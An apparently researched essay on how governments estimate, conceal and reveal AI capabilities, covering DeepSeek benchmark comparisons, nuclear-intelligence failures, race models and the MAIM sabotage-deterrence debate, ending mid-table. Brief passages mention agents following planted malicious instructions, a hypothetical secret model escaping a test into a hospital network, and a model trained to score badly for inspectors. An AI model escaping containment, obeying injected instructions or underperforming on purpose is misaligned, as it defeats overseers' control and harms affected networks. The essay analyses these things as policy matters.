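A rival can test an open-weight model privately on its own computers. Intelligence services seldom get to examine a foreign weapon so easily. The results set a lower bound on the developer's ability, because the developer can make a model at least that capable.

American government testers have done this openly. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. The models tested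 are now old, and the American government has an interest in the outcome because it wants customers to buy American AI.

Researchers often express such gaps as time. At the start of 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, estimated in December 2025 that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones. The two estimates measure slightly different gaps, because some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed. The lag can also vary by skill. In hacking, GLM 5.3 trailed Mythos by only about four months.

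Even the lower bound needs care. A developer can train a model to do well on popular benchmarks, so it may do worse on real work than its scores suggest. If a model learned from an American model's answers, its developer may not have been able to reach the same level alone. Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it poor tools or too little time.

A released model doesn't show the limit of what a country can build, because its developer may be keeping a better one private. A ministry could also train an open-weight model further on secret material, such as records of its own past hacking operations. If China's best public model is seven months behind America's, and a secret Chinese model is six months ahead of the public one, the secret model is only a month behind what Americans can buy. American laboratories have unreleased models as well, so the gap between the two countries'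 best systems may still be large. But a defender who prepares only for the public Chinese models could be six months out of date.

An open-weight release can also create false confidence. Because Chinese companies publish so much, foreign analysts can easily mistake the published models for the whole of Chinese AI. If those companies suddenly stopped publishing, the lower bound set by their past releases would stay the same while their real capability kept improving.

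### The record on nuclear programmes

Nobody can yet check estimates of secret AI programmes against the truth, but historians can check estimates of nuclear weapons programmes. A 2014 study of American estimates of foreign nuclear programmes, by the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, found serious errors in both directions, with overestimates more common. Some of the errors are hard to judge. If analysts say that a country could have a bomb in five years and its leaders then abandon the project, the analysts may have been right about what the country could do.

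On 20 September 1949, the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953 and could not have one before mid-1950, but the Soviet Union had already tested one on 29 August.

American intelligence also underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Analysts knew that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb, but when the bombing began the air planners had only two nuclear sites on their target list. United Nations inspectors later found more than 20 sites involved in the programme. One reason was that Iraq was enriching uranium with calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines that the Manhattan Project had used and the United States had then largely abandoned as inefficient. Analysts were watching for the imports needed for more modern methods and did not expect anyone to return to calutrons. Iraq also hid its work well, and the international inspectors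 who visited before the war saw only what it had declared.

Twelve years later the error was the opposite. In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of 2003, investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

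The first error helped to cause the second. Having missed so much in 1991, analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons again, so they took missing evidence as a sign of successful concealment. In the worked example's terms, they had moved from a low prior to a very high one. If an analyst starts at 80% and finds one sign of the same quality as before, her estimate should rise to 97%. If she looks for the sign and doesn't find it, her estimate should fall to 47%. But if she assumes that Iraq would hide the sign, finding nothing will leave her estimate at 80%.

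The evidence was also poor. The CIA thought that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, while experts at the Energy Department thought they were better suited to rockets. The rocket explanation was correct. The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons rested mainly on a story invented by an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom American officers had not been able to question directly. A second source appeared to support him, but the Pentagon's intelligence agency had already judged that source a fabricator, and its warning never reached the analysts who used the second source's reports.

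Analysts of AI could repeat either mistake. They might look for a giant training centre and miss a programme that reaches the same result with older chips or borrowed weights, as earlier analysts missed the calutrons. Or, after one bad surprise, they might treat every military building site as a hidden laboratory. Written dissents would help, though readers can overlook them. The 2002 estimate recorded the State Department intelligence bureau's objection to the nuclear judgement, but few people outside the agencies read that part before the war.

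### Who has been told to make the estimates

The American government has asked several bodies to follow foreign AI, but has published little about their findings. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the intelligence agencies to work with the Energy Department, CAISI and the White House to prioritise, collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier projects that matter for national security. It also asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how far American and foreign security services had adopted AI. CAISI's job included evaluating Chinese models, and its work on DeepSeek was an early result. Intelligence reports would normally be secret, so outsiders can't tell from the lack of published ones whether any exist.

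Congress gave a more specific order in the defence act for fiscal 2026. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the Pentagon to set up a committee by 1 April 2026 under the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must assess where adversaries' AI is heading, including any pursuit of AGI. Its report is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee ends on 31 December 2027.

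The committee's start was not promising. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had set it up or that it had met. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either, so this may mean little. But the committee has no staff or budget of its own, and has to meet only once every three months. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might hold only three or four meetings before reporting, and worry that its senior members will leave the work to subordinates. Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon in March for a briefing on its plans.

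*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), proposed in June for the next defence act, would create something closer to a permanent estimating office. It calls for a Pentagon cell to monitor China's progress towards AGI and produce classified assessments at least once a year. The cell would keep a database of Chinese military AI programmes, their key staff and their supply chains. It would also need people who understand both machine learning and the Chinese military. Such people might have recognised the significance of DeepSeek's papers before the stock market reacted.

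The most prominent new body, the "Super Intelligence Force", has a different job. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it on 4 October 2026, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026). Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Clayton oversees the American intelligence agencies, so he could easily ask them for an estimate of Chinese AI.

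The force's published tasks don't include one. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, at its first meeting, on 15 October, the force commissioned a study of the technology's risks and agreed to develop ways for laboratories to warn the government about breaches and hacks. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees, on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton describes incident reporting by AI companies as a central priority. Such reports could show how foreign hackers misuse American models but would reveal little about models that China keeps to itself.

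The force has 120 days, until February 2027, to finish. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the force's report would assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the department's task force will coordinate investigations and prosecutions, including those of foreign states that misuse AI. That task force has no role in estimating what those states can build.

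China has published no comparable order. The Ministry of State Security is the obvious body to make such estimates, and Chen Yixin's call in September for better monitoring and early warning suggests that it wants to improve them. The Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body created in 2023 to direct technology policy, would presumably read them. CSIS reports that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang heads the commission. Public Chinese analysis of American policy is easier to find. In June 2026, for example, Fudan University (2026) published a commentary on Trump's order that the American military and intelligence agencies adopt AI faster, less than three weeks after he signed it.

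## Reasons to conceal a capability and reasons to reveal it

A secret capability can help a state win a war, but it can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy the world automatically if anyone attacks. The Soviets haven't announced it yet, so it doesn't deter a rogue American general from ordering an attack.

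When a state announces a capability, its rival starts working on a defence. Most earlier scholars therefore thought states had little reason to reveal capabilities that depend on secrecy. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), argue that states have more reason to do so in a long peacetime competition, when they want political results and may never have to fight. They expect a state to be more willing to reveal a capability if the state has another way to achieve the same effect, and if it doubts that the rival can find a countermeasure.

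### Soviet submarines and Soviet radios

During the Cold War the US Navy used seabed microphones, aircraft and quiet submarines to find Soviet missile submarines, and sometimes followed one for weeks. The Soviet Union relied on these missile submarines to survive an American nuclear attack and strike back. In one of Green and Long's cases, the Americans let Moscow know that the submarines were vulnerable. The navy held exercises close to Soviet northern waters in the 1980s, and in 1986 it published a strategy that included hunting missile submarines.

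Both conditions more or less held. The Americans had several ways to find submarines and were unlikely to lose every method at once. The Soviet Union could build quieter submarines, which took many years, or keep its submarines near home under guard, which tied down much of its fleet. It did both. The case is an imperfect test, though, because John Walker, an American navy communications specialist, had been selling secrets to the Soviets since the late 1960s. The Soviets probably already knew much of what the Americans chose to reveal.

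The United States also kept secret a project called Canopy Wing, which looked for ways to disrupt the communications Soviet leaders would use to command their forces in a war. The Soviets could have fixed any weaknesses it found if they had known about them, and the Americans had no obvious substitute. In the 1980s an American soldier, James Hall, sold documents about the project to East Germany.

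### A hacking model and a planning model

A state with an AI model that finds zero-days might reveal one of them to prove what the model can do, since losing a single zero-day does it much less harm than alerting the rival to the model itself. Whether Green and Long's second condition holds depends on how quickly the target can patch its software.

The state could also reveal the model without revealing any flaw in the rival's systems. OpenAI did something like this when it described Astra's success against a hardened browser. To convince one rival privately, a state could hand over a few unknown flaws in software that both countries use. A slower method uses cryptography. The state writes a description of a flaw, computes a short code from it, and gives the rival only the code. After somebody has repaired the flaw, the state hands over the description, and the rival checks that it produces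 the same code. This proves that the state knew of the flaw before the repair, but not that an AI found it.

A model that plans military campaigns does not depend on a single weakness that a rival could repair. The rival could change its habits, deceive the sensors that supply the model's information, or build its own planning model, but all of these take time and may not work. If one did work, the state could fall back on human planners or train another model. The difficulty of countering the model and the state's ability to replace it both favour revealing that it exists, as long as the state protects its actual plans and the model's weights, since a rival with a copy could use it to predict what the state was likely to do next.

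But a planning model's quality is hard to prove. The state could invite foreign officers to watch it win war games, but they would suspect that it had chosen easy opponents. It could point to a successful campaign, but good officers might have won the same campaign without AI. Admiral Cooper said in March 2026 that American forces were using AI against Iran, but other countries could learn very little from this about how much better the planning had become. A state can easily prove the hacking model's ability, but may lose some of that ability by doing so.

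### Customers, regulators and imitators

The owner of an AI capability has other reasons to conceal it. A rival can't sabotage a data centre it doesn't know about, and thieves are less likely to target a laboratory that nobody thinks is important. Regulators also react to what developers announce. The Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Mythos and Fable after Anthropic had publicly described how good Mythos was at hacking.

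Announcing a capability can also speed up a race, because it shows rivals that the capability is possible. DeepSeek might have built R1 even if OpenAI had kept its own reasoning model secret, but it would have been unsure whether the effort would succeed. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange of letters about Green and Long's article, discusses the danger that revealing a capability helps others acquire it. For AI, this danger may matter more than the risk of countermeasures, because a rival can copy an idea much faster than it can build a countermeasure such as a quieter submarine.

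Companies still announce their models because they need customers and investors. Publishing results also helps them recruit researchers, who like to work on the best models and want credit for it. When a company reports that its own model is dangerous, as OpenAI did with Astra, it may gain some credibility with governments. The warning may also increase sales by advertising the model.

A ministry with a covert programme doesn't need customers, and its budget is usually secret, but it can benefit from allies. If it shares the model, or just the flaws the model finds, its allies can repair their networks and may offer intelligence in return. But each new partner adds people who could leak the secret. A government that relies on private developers has less choice, because the companies will usually announce a model before officials have decided whether to keep it secret.

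### Boasts and denials

Many wars would make no sense if a state could tell its rival how strong it was and be believed. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, explains why it can't. War destroys lives and wealth, so some peaceful settlement would usually leave both sides better off than fighting. But each side knows its own strength and determination better than its rival does, and each would get a better settlement by exaggerating them.

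Suppose two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 1, and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.05. B thinks A has a 50% chance of winning. It expects to get 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 from a war, so it will concede up to 0.55 to avoid one. But A has a secret hacking model that raises its chance to 70%. A expects 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65 from a war, so it won't accept 0.55. If A tells B about the model, B has no reason to believe the claim, because A would make it even without a model.

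A could prove its claim by demonstrating the model, but B would then repair its networks. If the repairs cut A's chance of winning to 55%, B will concede at most 0.60, and A would do better to say nothing and attack. If they cut it only to 65%, B will concede up to 0.70, so there is a settlement that A prefers to war. In general, proof can help the two sides avoid a war only if:

Fall in A's chance of winning from B's repairs < A's cost of war + B's cost of war

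Here the limit is 0.10, so a capability that stops working when the victim learns of it is dangerous even between governments that would rather not fight. Fearon describes a similar problem before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were confident of winning, while the Japanese thought their chances were about even. Japan couldn't have convincingly corrected the Russians without revealing its plans for a surprise attack.

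States sometimes try to fake their strength. CSBA, an American defence research group, includes the Homing Overlay Experiment among the cases in its report on selective disclosure. In the early 1980s, the US Army ran the experiment to try to hit one missile with another. American auditors later found a plan to put explosives in the target so that a near miss would look like a hit to Soviet observers. The first interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work. According to the auditors, the army had dropped the plan before it achieved a real hit in 1984.

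Claims about AI deserve the same suspicion. In September 2026 Trump claimed that the United States led China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. At the start of the year, Epoch AI had estimated an average lead of seven months. Trump may have been counting private models or military uses, but a president would want his rival to believe in a two-year lead whether or not it existed.

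A state will deny having a covert programme whether or not it has one, so a denial should hardly change an analyst's estimate. The Chinese embassy's denials of hacking are therefore weak evidence of innocence and no evidence of guilt. A claim is more credible if it would be hard or expensive to fake. DeepSeek's claims about R1 met that standard once anyone could download the weights and try the model.

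### Does knowing a rival's progress make a race safer?

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that secrecy was safer than openness in a simple model of a race to build a powerful AI. The argument for openness is that states that can't see each other may rush to beat an imaginary lead.

Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum m, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

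Score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI, and that team's safety level, s, is the probability that the AI causes no disaster. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

In the third case, suppose two teams are so hostile that each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If the leading team is ahead by 0.3, it can maintain a safety level of 0.3. If it were any more careful, the other team could overtake it by dropping all precautions. Less hostile teams can be more careful. If a rival's safe victory is worth half as much to a team as its own, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6.

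The table shows the average chance of disaster for two fully hostile teams. A larger m means that capability matters more compared with precautions.

| Maximum capability m | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing must choose one level of safety for every situation. When m is 2, capability will probably decide the race anyway, so cutting precautions gains the team too little to be worth the danger. If the teams know everything, some find they are nearly tied and cut their precautions to almost nothing. Others find they are far ahead and can be careful, but safety can't exceed 1 however large the lead, so the safety gained in these races doesn't make up for the safety lost in close ones.

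Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied the same three kinds of information but allowed for luck, so a state that performs slightly better may still lose. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous.

In this model, revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they find they are far apart, but makes them cut safety sharply if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the first effect is usually stronger, so a race in which capabilities are public is less risky than one in which each state knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed the most decisive race possible, in which the highest score always wins, and this explains most of the disagreement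 between the two papers.

The result that applies to AI therefore depends on what the states are racing to build. If the first state to build superintelligence would dominate the others, that race is highly decisive, and news of a close rival could be dangerous. A race to build hacking models looks less decisive, because rivals tend to catch up within months and a state that comes second can still use its model and repair its own systems.

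In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a state that is behind waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if it is either not very capable or only moderately hostile to the leader. A state that is both capable and very hostile may use it before catching up.

The leader may also be able to trade technical discoveries for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, describes a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the other state gives up one dangerous line of work. When being first brings a large advantage, the pact works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. The two governments would have to agree roughly how big that gap is, and Trump's figures would lead to a quite different bargain from Epoch AI's.

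In all these models, the information is true. A real government would receive boasts, denials and a rival's test scores, so it would be unsure even about "public" capabilities. It might also race to catch up with a rival that had falsely claimed to be ahead.

### What the watcher has to hide

An intelligence service that discovers a rival's covert AI programme has a source to protect. If its government accuses the rival in public, the rival will try to work out how the programme was discovered and may find the source.

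Revealing a capability can prompt a rival to counter it. In 1927, British ministers read deciphered Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with the Soviet Union. Moscow then switched to much stronger encryption, and for years British codebreakers could not read most of its important diplomatic messages.

A government may have good evidence that another state is breaking the rules but keep it secret to protect the satellite, intercept or spy that supplied it. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the "disclosure dilemma" in a 2019 article of that name about nuclear intelligence. They argue that an international organisation can help if it can receive such evidence in confidence. Its own inspectors can then check the evidence and publish what they find without revealing the original source.

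American intelligence helped the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to challenge North Korea over its plutonium. The agency's own measurements had already suggested that North Korea had produced more than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency's director showed its board American satellite pictures of two sites that North Korea appeared to have disguised. The pictures persuaded the board, and the agency demanded to inspect the sites. North Korea did not let the inspectors in, and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

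Governments also have reason to stay silent because, as Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), publicising a violation can encourage others to cheat by showing them that the rules are weaker than they thought. If Washington announced that China had a covert AI programme, for example, other countries might start their own.

No international inspectorate for AI exists, so a government with evidence about a rival's programme has to decide for itself how to use it. It can share the evidence with allies, confront the rival privately or say nothing. It can also quietly repair its networks or look for a second source that it is willing to reveal, such as a commercial satellite picture. Sometimes a government reveals the intelligence and accepts that it may lose the source. In the winter of 2021–22 the American and British governments published intelligence about Russia's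 plans to invade Ukraine, although this risked exposing their sources and did not stop the invasion.

A programme therefore isn't necessarily still secret just because no rival has accused the state of running it. A rival may have known about it for years, and the state may be relying on a surprise that the rival has prepared for.

### Proving restraint without inviting an attack

A state that has decided not to build a dangerous system may want to prove it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why this is difficult. Inspectors need to see enough to be sure that nobody is cheating, but what they see can also help an enemy plan an attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness would reveal cheating without giving an enemy too much help. Coe and Vaynman argue that often no such level existed, and find evidence of the problem in the great-power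 rivalry of the interwar years, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991.

In Iraq, UN inspectors visited military and security sites to look for forbidden weapons. Saddam Hussein feared they were also helping the Americans find targets. In December 1998 the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Reports a few weeks later revealed that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on his security services. Iraq had by then destroyed its forbidden weapons, but proving it required openness that had become dangerous to the regime.

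How much an AI inspection would reveal depends on what the inspectors need to see. The location of a large data centre is hardly a secret, so declaring it reveals little. Counting its chips would reveal more, because the rival would learn how much work an attack on the site would interrupt. Inspectors might want records from the machines to check whether the chips were training a forbidden model, but someone who understood those records could probably learn valuable training methods from them. Access to the model's weights would settle some questions about its capability, but the inspectors might copy them.

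A test in a sealed room might be safer, because inspectors could bring their own questions and leave with only the scores, if both sides trusted the computer that ran the test. But the owner could show them a weaker model, or train the real one to do badly. A promise to limit the number of chips is therefore easier to verify safely than a promise not to train a model for hacking, but it leaves the state more room to misuse the chips it has declared.

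### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to tell each other

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to exchange warnings about AI incidents, which requires much less openness than an arms agreement. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The proposal left out American controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four days after the proposal, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations (Yicai, *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026).

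After Xi Jinping's state visit that week, each government published its own account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both accounts include a dialogue about risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American account uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", while the Chinese account uses "AI". They also differ on whether the next exchange will happen "by November" (the American wording) or "in November" (the Chinese). The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

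Neither text defines an incident. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that it was also unclear what information each side would share. By mid-November the governments still hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

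Warning a rival about an accident can reveal a secret capability. Suppose that a secret Chinese model escaped during a test and entered an American hospital's network, much as OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face. Beijing could warn Washington and help to stop the model, but this would reveal that the model existed and what it could do. If Beijing kept quiet and the Americans traced the attack, they might think it was deliberate. Washington would also have to decide whether to believe a warning, since a state caught spying could claim that its AI agents had escaped. A warning would be more credible if the two sides had already exchanged accurate warnings about smaller accidents. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before an emergency.

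In September Trump had ruled out going much further because, he said, America was ahead. "I'm not looking to open it up," he told reporters. On 10 November Bessent described a slightly broader exchange. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two governments to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release, and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Sharing a test would show each side what the other worries about, but not how the other's secret models had scored.

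Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself.

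The Chinese account was vaguer. According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Each side would also find it hard to check whether the other was keeping such a promise, because it is hard to tell from outside whether an officer thinks about each target or approves every one in a second.

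United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reports that the next AI dialogue was due on 27 November, under the same trade consultations. Neither government appears to have published any results from the dialogue by early December. Military contacts were further along. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and that a maritime safety group met in Shanghai later that month. The two militaries were still negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents as Trump and Xi prepared to meet for the fourth time that year. Disagreements within the American government had slowed the negotiations.

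## Sabotage of a rival's programme

A government that discovers a rival's dangerous AI programme might try to stop it. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper argues that states would try to stop any rival project that seemed close to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither of two nuclear powers dares to attack because the other would strike back.

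Their argument has five steps:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate all the others, and might even overcome their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, it would endanger them too.
2. Rival governments understand this, and watch each other's projects closely enough to notice such an attempt in time.
3. They can disrupt the project, because it depends on expensive computers in large, exposed buildings.
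4. They would rather disrupt it and risk retaliation than wait to see what the rival does with superintelligence.
5. A state that expects to lose its project in this way has little reason to attempt it.

This is partly a forecast of how states will behave and partly a recommendation that governments strengthen the standoff, because it could slow AI development and prevent one country from taking control. Someone could accept the forecast and still think the recommendation reckless.

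Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a state to escalate gradually, from espionage to covert cyberattacks on the project, then open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally hostilities unrelated to AI. The milder steps cost less and give the rival a chance to back down. The three also want countries to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The higher steps require much better information. An intelligence service needs only a lead to start spying. A government considering bombing a data centre would want to know which site the project uses, whether the work could continue elsewhere, and whether the project is close to superintelligence. Hendrycks's main example of a dangerous project is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs develop the next generation of AI without human help. Satellite pictures can't show whether a data centre's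 chips are doing that.

### Seeing the threat in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that MAIM could work only if both sides could observe each other much better than they can now. He describes four problems. Chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. Progress may come in bursts, which would leave a rival little time to notice and respond. The work is spread over many organisations, including at least a dozen laboratories in the United States. And the spying that MAIM requires could itself cause a conflict, because a service that steals test results to check on a rival's progress may also obtain the rival's training methods.

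Arnold worries most that a government with poor intelligence about its rival might attack out of fear. If it suspects the rival is close to superintelligence, waiting for better evidence could be fatal. The rival knows this, so it may expect an attack and strike first. Each side would also have a reason to spread false information understating its own progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They answer that this would be true of any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least adds talks, inspections and agreed steps of escalation. They also argue that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to act.

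This answers only part of Arnold's objection. Governments would misread each other even without MAIM, but a government that has prepared its sabotage in advance can act on a mistake much faster. The time available is also uncertain, since some researchers think a recursion could take days or weeks.

An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point compares detecting superintelligence with detecting the first Soviet atomic test. In 1949 American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive dust from the explosion. Some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb until they saw more evidence. Superintelligence would probably leave nothing as distinctive as fallout, and governments might recognise it only gradually.

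The essay gives other reasons to doubt the nuclear comparison. The bomb's power was obvious after Hiroshima, while electricity and the internet took years or decades to change economies. If superintelligence also took years to have an effect, rivals would have more time to respond and less reason to panic. In addition, private companies lead AI development, and an AI, unlike a bomb, might pursue its own aims.

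Hendrycks and Khoja respond to such comparisons by arguing that MAIM doesn't work like MAD. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on disrupting a project beforehand, so it doesn't require protected second-strike weapons or proof of who attacked. They are right about this difference, but it makes detection more important. A government would know without spies that a nuclear weapon had destroyed one of its cities, but under MAIM it would have to act while the danger was still only predicted.

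### Drawing the line

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. There must be a line that the rival has to cross to do the forbidden thing, and the state making the threat must be able to monitor that line and explain clearly where it is. That state also needs the means and the will to carry out the threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must take into account what it stands to lose and gain.

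MIRI thinks the weakest part of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is its red line, the point at which a state would sabotage a rival's programme. If the line were fully automated AI research, states would act at almost the last possible moment. An earlier line is hard to define because training a model to write better software usually makes it better at AI research too, and even its developers can't reliably predict by how much. A state could also hand research over to AI gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

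According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But without inspections, a state may be unable to tell when its rival's programme has crossed the threshold for sabotage, so the threat is weak until inspections are in place.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend automated research as a usable red line, and argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise one. American generals, for example, have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, but no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Mild sabotage could clarify the limit if talks fail to.

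An attack on the American electricity supply is an imperfect analogy for automated research, because Americans would know at once that an attack had cut off their power. The only uncertainty would be how their government would respond. With automated research, the two sides might disagree about whether it had happened.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage could stop a determined state. In the war games its essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress, though more slowly. The sample of games is small, but they suggest that sabotage may only delay a project. A state that wants to deter its rival would then have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would make a wider war more likely.

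The essay recommends acting much earlier, by limiting the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Chips are easier to count than research assistants, but limiting them would also hold back many harmless uses of AI.

### Whether the threat would change anything

The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected that a state would lose its programme whether it gave in to the threat or ignored it and was sabotaged. If the outcomes are equally bad, the state may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

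Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states should threaten only the most dangerous work, such as a recursion. A state that complied could keep the rest of its AI industry. Even a state that refused would have to spend time and money protecting its project, which would slow the project down. This is a good reply if states can separate the dangerous work from the rest, but MIRI's objections give reason to doubt that they can.

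Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* summarises the other RAND objections. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. And a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could use it to prevent the attack, so the threat might encourage that state to hurry. The RAND researchers feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

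They also called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reject this description because they regard the attempt to dominate other countries through superintelligence as aggression, and sabotage as self-defence. A government that believed its own project was for research or defence would regard the sabotage as aggression and would probably retaliate.

### How much states fear domination

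The argument depends on governments believing that a rival with superintelligence could rule them. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country would get so far ahead, since the United States and China seem to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that using AI to automate AI research could turn a few months' lead into an overwhelming one, and that leading developers plan to do so for this reason.

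Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. A new drug would still need trials, and a new weapon would still need a factory. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see no moment of decisive defeat approaching. Their view could change, and leaders' beliefs matter more here than whether those beliefs are right.

Delaney puts rough probabilities on the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). For simplicity, he assumes the United States is ahead and China has to decide whether to attack.

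| Claim | Delaney's probability | Main reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
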